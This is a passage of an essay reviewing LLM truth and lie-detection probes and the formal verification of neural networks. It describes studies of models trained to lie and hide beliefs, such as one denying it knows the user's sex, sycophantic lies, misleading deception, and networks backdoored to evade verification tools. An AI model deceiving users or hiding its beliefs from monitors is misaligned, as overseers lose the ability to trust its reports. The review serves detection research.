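Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem comes from the loss itself, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions France. If the question mentions France, the probe gives the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0. If it does not, the probe does the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe's answers have nothing to do with truth. The property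 CCS finds therefore depends on which properties are prominent in the activations. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, removing the most prominent difference between the two versions does not guarantee that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions in the activations. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. Then, roughly,

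*a* = *t* *g* + *t* *s* *q*

where *g* is a general truth direction, and *q* is a direction that separates true from false statements but reverses when the statement contains "not". If all the training statements lack "not", *s* is always +1 and the difference of means points along *g* + *q*. For a negated statement, the probe's score is then

*t* (*g* − *q*) · (*g* + *q*) = *t* (|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

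If *q* is longer than *g*, the score has the wrong sign for every negated statement, so a probe can do worse than guessing. If *q* and *g* are equally long, the score gives no information about whether a negated statement is true. Training on equal numbers of negated and non-negated statements cancels *q* and leaves *g*.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in models from several families. Their classifier separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

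The roles of the two directions now appear to change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they mislabelled almost every negated statement. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers *g* dominated, and the same kind of probe handled negation well. Tests on statements without negation would have given no reason to choose layer 15 over layer 5.

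### Topics, wording and languages

Most current studies use AUROC, the same ranking score as Duan, on which guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, transfer between topics is often good. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. A varied training set seems to help. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on city locations.

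Truth probes transfer less well to statements that the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without really counting. On similar statements about five cities, the probe's AUROC was 0.57. Another probe, trained on one-step sums, did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums. The subject stayed the same within each series, so testing on varied topics alone would not have revealed the weakness.

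Changes in wording can also affect whether a probe transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction for a probe became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes for deceptive output can score above 0.96 on clean tests and still fail badly when the style changes. Training on varied styles raised the average score on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 in models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. After this training, probes no longer appeared to do worse in the larger model.

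The evidence for transfer across languages is weaker. Bürger and colleagues found that two directions were still enough when they included German statements, but German is closely related to English and common in training data.

A perfect transfer score can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about history, using a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the probe scored 1.000 on both geography and science. But every prompt for a lie began by proposing a game of fiction, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected this difference. The geography and science tests could not rule this out because their prompts followed the same formats.

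### From false statements to lies

A lie detector has to do more than recognise false statements. By a common definition, a lie is a false statement from a speaker who believes the opposite, so a sincere mistake is not a lie. Some deception also involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models could reliably deceive this way, using misleading statements. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag these.

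Ying and colleagues tested their probes on two unusual kinds of lie. For *sycophantic lies*, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that as a lie. For *expectation-inverted lies*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the agreement to be dishonest and counted as the lie. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on both.

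The second result, a score near 0.5, suggests that the probes reliably tracked neither literal truth nor honesty towards the user in this setting. The labels for expectation-inverted lies are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked only literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user should have scored close to 1.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specialised ones. But such a probe may be adding up several specialised patterns. In a test with a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones on average, while shifting them along a general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction carries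 information about truth, but it is doubtful that the model uses it, and if the model doesn't, the direction would not count as a representation.

Combining probes may be less useful than choosing the right one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal deception probe improved detection scores by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved them by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because they chose the matches after seeing the results. In practice, someone would have to know which type of deception to expect.

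*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the hardest test so far. It compares lies that a model tells because the prompt asks for them with lies that it has learned to tell through training. The second kind is closer to what worries safety researchers, a capable system that hides an objective it acquired in training.

Cooney and colleagues first had to make sure that the trained models were lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still represent the sky as blue, but it might also have come to represent it as green, or have learned only to repeat the claim. They found little evidence of hidden beliefs in most of the seven existing families of models they surveyed, so they trained 13 new ones whose written reasoning revealed the belief. One model had learned that its user was female. When asked to translate "I went to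 the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée" and explained in its reasoning that the user was female, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's sex.

They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies learned through training |
|---|---|---|
| Two existing detectors, one using activations and one using output probabilities | 0.81–0.85 | 0.52 and 0.50 |
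| New activation probe, applied after a follow-up question | 0.81–0.85 | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | not in this range | 0.82 |

The range of 0.81 to 0.85 covers the three detectors in the first two rows but not the language model in the last row, so that model's cell has no figure to compare. The language model's score of 0.82 is also partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only models whose written reasoning revealed the belief. This detector would have much less evidence if a system hid its reasoning.

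Model size does not explain the fall. On lies that a prompt asked for, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. Cooney and colleagues also checked an influential earlier probe, whose developers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. They conclude that lie detectors may still be useful alongside other evidence but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

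### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a probe works in one setting and fails in another, the labels may be at fault. A model that changes its answer after an expert disagrees may be lying, or it may now represent the expert's answer as correct. If the labels are sound, there are three main explanations, and they call for different repairs:

- The model may lack the concept in the new setting, perhaps because it cannot work out which statements are true. No probe can then help.
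- The probe may have found a correlate, such as the absence of "not" or a familiar style. Better training data should fix it.
- The model may represent truth differently in the two settings. Each setting then needs its own probe, or one that combines several patterns.

Two experiments help tell these apart. The researcher first trains a new probe on labelled cases from the new setting, B, and tests it on other cases from B. She then trains a probe on cases from both B and the original setting, A, and tests it on a third setting, C, that she did not use in training.

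| Explanation | Trained on B, tested on B | Trained on A and B, tested on C |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept in B | fails | uninformative |
| The first probe found a correlate | works | usually works |
| The representation differs by context | works | usually fails |

On the counting statements, the probe trained on two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but a new probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about which of the longer statements were true that the old probe did not detect. For three-step sums preceded by "Is the following correct?", even a new probe scored only 0.59. This suggests that the model lacks the concept, though Poulis and colleagues note that it might encode the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Checking whether the model answers the sums correctly would help to decide between these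 explanations.

When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, their probes also improved on negated statements about Spanish words, which the data did not include. We would expect this if the earlier probes had relied on a correlate of truth. Kumar's result fits the same explanation, because training probes on varied styles helped with styles they had not been trained on.

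Sycophantic lies are harder to classify. A new probe trained on them works, so the model contains the information needed to detect them. The probe trained on every kind of lie also works, but Ying and colleagues tested it on the same kinds it had trained on, so there was no setting C. Two other findings favour a difference in representation. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-weight model before it was trained as a chatbot and 0.62 afterwards, which suggests that this training made the patterns less similar. Ying and colleagues also erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but some no longer transferred, so different kinds of truth must share some patterns and not others.

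Failure on C is not conclusive, since the combined probe may have found another correlate or C may have its own pattern. The researcher can get more direct evidence by intervening, shifting activations in B along the direction from A and checking whether the model's answers change. If they change as they do in A, the model uses the same pattern in both, and a probe that fails in B has probably picked up something else as well.

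### Truths that nobody can label

All these experiments need correct labels in the new setting, and people don't have those labels when a video of a diamond would fool them. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit such statements equally well, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community".

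Researchers could use popular misconceptions to partly test whether a probe tracks truth. They would collect false statements that most people believe but that the model can correctly reject, and see whether the probe rejects them too. A probe that tracks common belief would fail, but one that tracks expert belief would pass, because the researchers relied on experts to find the misconceptions. The test therefore cannot show whether a probe would also reject errors that nobody has noticed.

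CCS partly avoids this limit because it uses no labels, so it can't learn human mistakes from them. But the statements experts accept are nearly as consistent as the true ones, so consistency alone gives little reason to expect CCS to find a probe for truth rather than one for expert opinion.

Testing lie detectors involves a similar difficulty, which Cooney and colleagues call a form of circularity. They need examples of a model lying, but to show that it is lying they must already have some way to find out what it believes. Their test can therefore include only lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting. It would leave out a model that hid its belief equally well in its answers, reasoning and behaviour.

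## Why checking the weights requires a formal specification

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, whereas a test covers only cases that somebody has collected and can judge. Researchers have produced such proofs about small neural networks. But a proof needs a mathematical statement of what the network should do, and nobody has written one for "pedestrian". The engineer therefore cannot prove that her network will recognise every pedestrian, even though she can read every weight in it.

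### A proof about two units

Let *f* now stand for the function that a network computes, so that *f*(*x*) is its output for the input *x*. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the verification problem, which is to decide whether

for all *x*, *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*)).

A formal specification consists of a condition *P* on the input and a condition *Q* on the output. An input that meets *P* but whose output fails *Q* is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the model violates the specification. Showing that the model satisfies it requires a proof that no counterexample exists.

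A network with two units is enough to show how such a proof works:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

ReLU, a function that many networks use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Let *P* be the condition that *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and let *Q* be the condition that the output is above 0.1. Infinitely many inputs satisfy *P*, so nobody can determine whether *Q* holds for all of them by trying each one.

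The quickest method follows ranges of numbers through the network:

1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The output is therefore between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This neither proves that the output is above 0.1 nor provides a counterexample. The lower limit of 0 is too low because it comes from using two different values of *x*₁ at once, 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second.

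A more careful method keeps the formulas instead of the ranges. Both units stay positive for every input that *P* allows, so ReLU has no effect and

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂.

Since *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output is between 0.2 and 0.4. This proves the property for every input in the range.

If *x*₁ can go down to 0, the second unit's sum can be negative, so the proof has to split into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the output is still 2*x*₂. If *x*₁ is smaller, the second unit gives 0 and the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. When *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0.1, the output is exactly 0.1, not above it, so the property is false.

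Each unit that can be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 50 such units, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Good tools rule out most of these cases, large groups at a time, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on every instance.

### The same proof for "pedestrian"

Suppose the engineer's network receives a grey frame of 112 by 112 pixels, which is a list of 12,544 numbers. She wants to prove that

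for all *x*, if *x* shows a pedestrian, then *f*(*x*) is "pedestrian".

The first step of the earlier proof took the limits on *x*₁ and *x*₂ from *P*. Here the verification tool would need limits on the pixels, but a pedestrian can be dark or bright and can stand anywhere in the frame, so any single pixel can have any value. If the engineer sets the limits to allow every value, *P* covers every possible frame, including frames of empty roads. The tool would then have to prove that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every frame, which is false of any useful network.

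Whether a frame shows a pedestrian depends on how its pixels combine, and she has no formula for that. Without one, the tool can't start the check, even though it has the whole of *f*. She would have the same problem verifying a probe instead of the network's answer, because the claim "The probe's score is high whenever the frame shows a pedestrian" contains the same undefined *P*.

*Q* is also undefined for the bank's customer-service model. In the statement "If a customer asks about a joint account, the answer is honest", neither clause is a mathematical condition.

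### From weights to standards

The general argument has three premises:

1. The weights, together with the network's design, fix what the network computes.
2. Whether the network is correct depends on how this function compares with a standard, which determines the right output for each input.
3. The standard is not in the weights.

Therefore, nobody can establish from the weights alone that a network is correct. A proof of correctness also needs a formal specification of what counts as correct, because a proof can use only what someone has stated mathematically.

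An example from Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), helps show why the second and third premises are plausible. Bollig describes two networks with the same layout, each with two inputs and three ReLU units. The first always outputs the larger of its inputs. The second has less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that what it computes is less clear. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

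The second network looks like a rough attempt to find the larger of two numbers. Suppose its maker wanted it to do that with an error of at most 1 for inputs between 0 and 10. A case-by-case proof like the one above shows that the error never exceeds 0.853, so the network is correct. If the maker wanted an error of at most 0.1, the network is incorrect, because it outputs 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. The weights are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which tolerance the maker wanted.

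The third premise applies even to a language model, whose weights carry a great deal of information about how people use the word "pedestrian", and perhaps even a perfect copy of the human concept. The weights may also contain a pattern for people on crosswalks, and another for whatever people would mistake for a pedestrian in a blurry photograph. An inspector needs knowledge from outside the weights to decide which of these patterns is the standard.

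The same argument applies to ordinary software. A program's code does not determine its purpose, but programmers can often write that purpose down. For example, a sorting program should return the same items it received, with none smaller than the one before it. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that complete, traditional specifications like this also suit networks that learn such tasks. They consider a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, to write for tasks that imitate human perception, so the difficulty comes from the task rather than from the use of a network.

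### Legs and torsos

The obvious remedy is to define "pedestrian" in simpler terms. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried this in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, which examines whether ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, can apply to software built with machine learning. The standard assumes that developers have completely specified each component's safety requirements.

They suggest that something is a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. They also suggest that every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. They claim only that these conditions hold with high likelihood, and exceptions are easy to find. A shop mannequin meets the first condition, and a street performer on tall stilts fails the second. Someone in a wheelchair fails the first and meets the second, so the two conditions don't determine whether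 that person is a pedestrian.

Even a flawless version of the first condition would not help a verification tool. In logical notation, it says roughly that a frame *x* shows a pedestrian if it contains parts *l*, *l*′, *a*, *a*′, *t* and *h* such that

Leg(*l*), Leg(*l*′), Arm(*a*), Arm(*a*′), Torso(*t*), Head(*h*) and Connected(*l*, *l*′, *a*, *a*′, *t*, *h*).

The tool now needs a condition on pixels for "leg". Legs can be bare, hidden by a long coat or half covered by a parked van, so "leg" is about as hard to define as "pedestrian". Defining it by "thigh", "knee" and "foot" adds more words that need conditions on pixels. Salay and Czarnecki relate this regress to the symbol grounding problem, and it has the same structure as Harnad's dictionary.

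The regress would stop if some level were defined in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a wire frame that a program can fit to an image. They cite a method of this sort that detects pedestrians successfully, but it learns partly from labelled pictures, so part of the standard still comes from examples.

Another way to stop the regress is to use a trained network to define what counts as a leg. Researchers already verify networks against other networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of problems in which one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Such a proof shows that the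 two networks agree, and it would be just as valid if both had learned the same wrong idea of distance.

### Learning because there is no definition

The definition is missing because people use machine learning for tasks they find hard to define precisely. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people also need a precise definition to verify what the machine has learned. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, likewise say that people use neural networks exactly when they have no logical specification. Bollig observes that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, we would probably no longer need a network.

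Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule for carmakers that would require developers to check first whether they could completely specify a safety requirement. If they could, they would have to write a conventional program. Any learned component built under the rule would therefore lack a complete specification.

The circle that Geng and colleagues describe holds for concepts like "pedestrian", which people can apply but not define, but not for tasks that people can define and still use a network for. For example, another set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The power at each point of the grid has to match the flows in the lines connected to it, and lines and generators have upper and lower limits. Engineers can write all of this as equations and inequalities, but they still train networks to predict the solutions. A tool can then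 try to prove that a network never violates the constraints by more than a set amount.

### Where the inputs are physical quantities

The best-known networks that researchers can verify are those in ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each is small, with about 13,000 weights. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the input is five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, covering distance, angles and speeds. The output is one of five pieces of advice: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed.

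The engineers who designed the system wrote down nine properties it should have. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" becomes a range of angles around zero, and "moving towards the aircraft" a range for the intruder's heading. With ranges for the distance and the two speeds, *P* has the same form as in the two-unit example, and a tool can start checking immediately. *Q* is the condition that the network does not choose "clear of conflict".

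ACAS Xu receives the angle directly as one of its five input numbers, but the camera network receives 12,544 pixels, none of which is a leg. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it would remain even if the camera network were as small as ACAS Xu.

Property 3 rules out one bad answer in one kind of situation. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, so the property is only part of a definition of good advice. The specification also doesn't define "intruder." It leaves that hard concept to the sensor system, which has to detect an aircraft and measure where it is. If that system reports a flock of birds as an aircraft, the proof about the network remains valid, but the advice is for avoiding an aircraft that isn't there.

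Cordeiro and colleagues call a related difficulty the embedding gap. People want to prove something about aircraft or switches, but the proof is about lists of numbers that stand for them. For example, developers may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Restricting the inputs to these two values splits the proof into cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. People usually avoid this by allowing every value between 0 and 1. The tool may then report a failure at 0.97, a meaningless value that the network would never receive.

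### What people can check without a definition

People find faults in networks without defining anything, which may seem to count against the argument. When researchers discovered that an image classifier had attached the label "wolf" to snow, they did not need a definition of a wolf to know that something was wrong. Salay and Czarnecki agree that someone who walks through the workings of a trained pedestrian classifier can identify "bad logic" without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

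Finding a fault in a network requires much less than proving the network correct. An inspector needs only one condition that the network violates, and people can state many conditions to check, such as that snow on the ground should not make the network classify a dog as a wolf. Each condition is a small piece of the standard, and it comes from the inspector, not the weights. If she finds no fault, she has learned only that the network violates none of the conditions she thought of and could recognise in the weights. She may also see a fault where there is none. For example, a pedestrian detector that responds to crosswalk stripes may be using them sensibly, as a sign of where people are likely to step out.

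Salay and Czarnecki estimated how far a readable network could make up for a missing specification. They worked out what share of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still be usable, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly.

| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the network but have no specification | 50% | 52% |
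| People have a specification but cannot read the network | 26% | 97% |

These figures count methods, not the faults each method would find. They still suggest that better interpretability would be very valuable for verification, but that even perfect interpretability would leave half of the standard's methods unusable.

People recognise pedestrians without a definition, and a network can too. It might apply the human concept without a single error. Nearly every frame has a right answer, set by people's judgement, and the engineer can find it by showing someone the frame. But each judgement settles only one frame. Many judgements together can put an upper bound on how often the network fails on similar cases, as 3,000 error-free tests did, but they can't rule out failure altogether.

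Mangal and colleagues think researchers should accept this and aim for statements about probability. They argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs. This seems a sensible aim for a car, but the engineer has to know how likely each kind of input is, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that people typically have to estimate this from the data they have. They also warn that measuring a rare failure by sampling may take a prohibitive number of samples. They hope to reduce that number by analysing the network mathematically, but for "pedestrian" a person would still have to judge the samples.

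A third objection is that the engineer's labelled examples already give her a precise standard. "For each of these 100,000 frames, the network gives the human label" is a formal specification, and she can verify it by running the network 100,000 times. But it doesn't cover any other frame. Salay and Czarnecki say that a specification is valuable for safety because, unlike a training set, it covers a potentially infinite set of cases.

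Verification researchers therefore specify a small region around each example. Let *x*₀ be a labelled frame. Let *P* be the condition that every pixel of *x* differs from the same pixel of *x*₀ by at most a small amount ε, and let *Q* be the condition that the network gives *x* the same label as *x*₀. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if *Q* holds whenever *P* does. *P* gives the tool the limits on pixels that "pedestrian" did not. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers would prefer to cover all the inputs a network will receive in use, but this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers use small regions around the training examples instead.

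Geng and colleagues regard this as an extremely overfitted way to learn a specification. In their example of a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, the regions that a tool could verify around three reference points covered 4.23% of the area in which the advice is "weak left". Coverage of street scenes would be far lower. If a man takes one more step, many pixels change by more than ε, and the new frame falls outside the region around the old one. A region around a photograph of a jogger also won't contain a photograph of a woman pushing a bicycle.

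### What current tools can verify

The annual competition gives a good idea of which problems researchers now consider within reach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an edition with 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems about 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years. Its method is a much more refined version of the two-unit proof. It works out limits on each unit and, where those limits are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

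The following selection from Ladner and colleagues gives an idea of the sizes.

| Task of the network | Weights | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advice |
| Classify small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives small changes |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Label survives small changes |
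| Classify small pictures into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes |
| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives changes to one or more pixels |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool scores nothing if it runs out of time. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Geng and colleagues found it impractical to verify much broader properties of a similar network, VGG-19, with the tools they had. The two transformers are tiny because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered pictures correctly. Current language models are also transformers but are vastly larger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for an open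 model with 27 billion weights, nearly 200 times as many as VGG-16 has.

The competition includes a language task, in which a network with about 4,000 weights classifies sentences using 30 input numbers. Even if a tool could check a model millions of times larger, it would still need a formal specification, and faster computers would not provide one for the word "honest".

Of these tasks, traffic sign recognition is closest to the engineer's problem. The specifications cover three German test images for each of three networks, with five sizes of permitted change per image, for a total of 45 problems. One of the networks recognises 96.45% of German signs but only 81.50% of Chinese signs in the categories the two countries share. A tool could prove all 15 German properties of this network without revealing that weakness, because none of the regions these properties cover contains a Chinese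 sign.

Proofs also describe an idealised version of the network, because most tools calculate with exact real numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds after every step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that a tool cannot detect if it ignores rounding, and others who found inputs that violated a supposedly proven property when the network ran on a real machine.

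Rounding makes it hard to agree on what counts as a counterexample. In the two-unit example, the inputs 0 and 0.1 gave an output of exactly 0.1, but the property required more than 0.1. A common computer format stores 0.1 as roughly 0.1000000015, so a program using it could conclude that these inputs satisfied the property. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to meet the input condition exactly. If it meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claim a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise.

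The tools can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. To guard against errors, some tools produce a certificate with each proof, which a much simpler program can check.

Outside the competition, the tools can fail even on a modest camera network. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 weights to steer a small robot along a road made of Lego plates. The network had to estimate the coordinates of the centre of the track from a greyscale picture of 112 by 112 pixels. The team wanted to prove that a slight change to a picture could not move the estimate very far.

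They found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification, because it required a network that chooses between labels. Two other tools did not support the network's design, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". A sixth gave limits on the network's estimate of the horizontal coordinate, which were 9 and 107 when every pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale. With changes of 0.01, the limits were 1 and 112, the full width of the picture. Adding the property to the network's training objective hardly changed these limits. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide limits as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the limits may also be wide because of the method, as the range from 0 to 0.6 was in the two-unit example.

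A tighter result would have shown only that the robot's estimate was stable around the test pictures. The estimate could still have been far from the centre of the track, because a network that output the same point for every picture would have passed.

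## Specifications that do not define the concept directly

Nobody can specify which frames show a pedestrian, so verification researchers specify something easier and prove facts about that instead. Such a proof can be valid, but the engineer needs an extra assumption to conclude anything about pedestrians from it, and that assumption usually involves the undefined concept.

### Neighbourhoods and partial definitions

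The most common substitute is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label throughout a small region around each labelled picture. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured how little this covers in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but any two pictures of the same digit differed by much more than that in at least one pixel. Geng and colleagues later found that even regions allowing a change of 0.2 covered none of the test pictures. A tool could therefore prove that the network is stable around every training picture without proving anything about the test pictures.

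Both the label and the assumption that the permitted changes never alter the right answer depend on the human concept. The assumption is safe for tiny changes, but for larger ones someone has to decide which pictures count as similar. Geng and colleagues ask whether a picture and a crop of it should count as similar. Cropping a street scene, for example, can remove the pedestrian and so change the right answer.

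In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, and add requirements for the training data to make up for the rest. The specification includes a sufficient condition, which guarantees that something is a pedestrian, and a necessary condition, which every pedestrian meets. They tried to write a sufficient condition by describing a standing body, and a necessary condition by limiting height to eight feet. The training examples have to cover anything that meets only the necessary condition, such as a person in a wheelchair.

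They also suggest *invariances*, which are changes to the input that should not affect the output. If *g* is such a change, then

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every frame *x*.

The change might add snow, alter the lighting or move the whole picture one pixel to the right. Conditions like these are attractive because they don't mention legs or torsos.

Even the last one, though, is too strong if taken literally. Suppose *g* fills the empty column on the left with black. The engineer's frames are 112 pixels wide, so after 112 shifts every frame is completely black. A network that gave the same answer before and after each shift would therefore give every frame the answer it gives a black one. The condition has to be limited to shifts that keep any pedestrian in view, but "pedestrian" is the undefined word. A network that never detects anyone would also satisfy every invariance.

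Partial specifications are still useful. Engineers can build an invariance into a network's design, reward it during training or check it while the car drives. Salay and Czarnecki add constraints from context, for example that a figure in a shop window, which may be a mannequin, is not a pedestrian.

Their best suggestion may be to replace the requirement with a stricter one that people can specify. For example, a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and engineers can program obstacle detection with suitable sensors. This is not enough if the car can avoid only one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

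### Learning the missing condition

Engineers can also train a network to recognise the cases that a specification should cover. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) gave an early example in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to compute the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

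Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in pixels. They therefore trained a small network *h*, a kind of probe, to recognise such roads from the Audi network's activations near its output. The statement to prove became:

for every activation *a* in *S*, if *h*(*a*) = 1, the network does not steer far to the left.

This leaves out the early layers, so the tool has far less to analyse. To choose *S*, they recorded the lowest and highest value of each unit over the training images. If a unit varied between −0.1 and 0.6, *S* contained only activations with that unit in that range. Separate ranges were often too loose, for the same reason as in the two-unit proof, so in some cases they also limited the difference between neighbouring units. The proof does not apply to activations outside *S*, so a monitor has to warn if one occurs while the car is driving.

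Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right-hand bend, and they suspect that a limitation of the network itself is the reason. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, *h* did little better than chance, apparently because the layers near the output had discarded that information.

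The proof assumes that if *h* is right about every training image, it is right about every possible image. This may not hold, because the training images came from one segment of a German motorway, and truth probes with excellent scores have failed in new settings. Cheng and colleagues therefore also consider an imperfect *h*. Let γ be the probability that the road bends to the right and *h* fails to recognise it. The proof does not cover those images, so they claim a guarantee only with probability 1 − γ.

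Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, made the learned condition a separate network, which they call a *specification network*. Let *f* be a network that drives a car, and train a second network *g* to detect stop signs. The specification is then

if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

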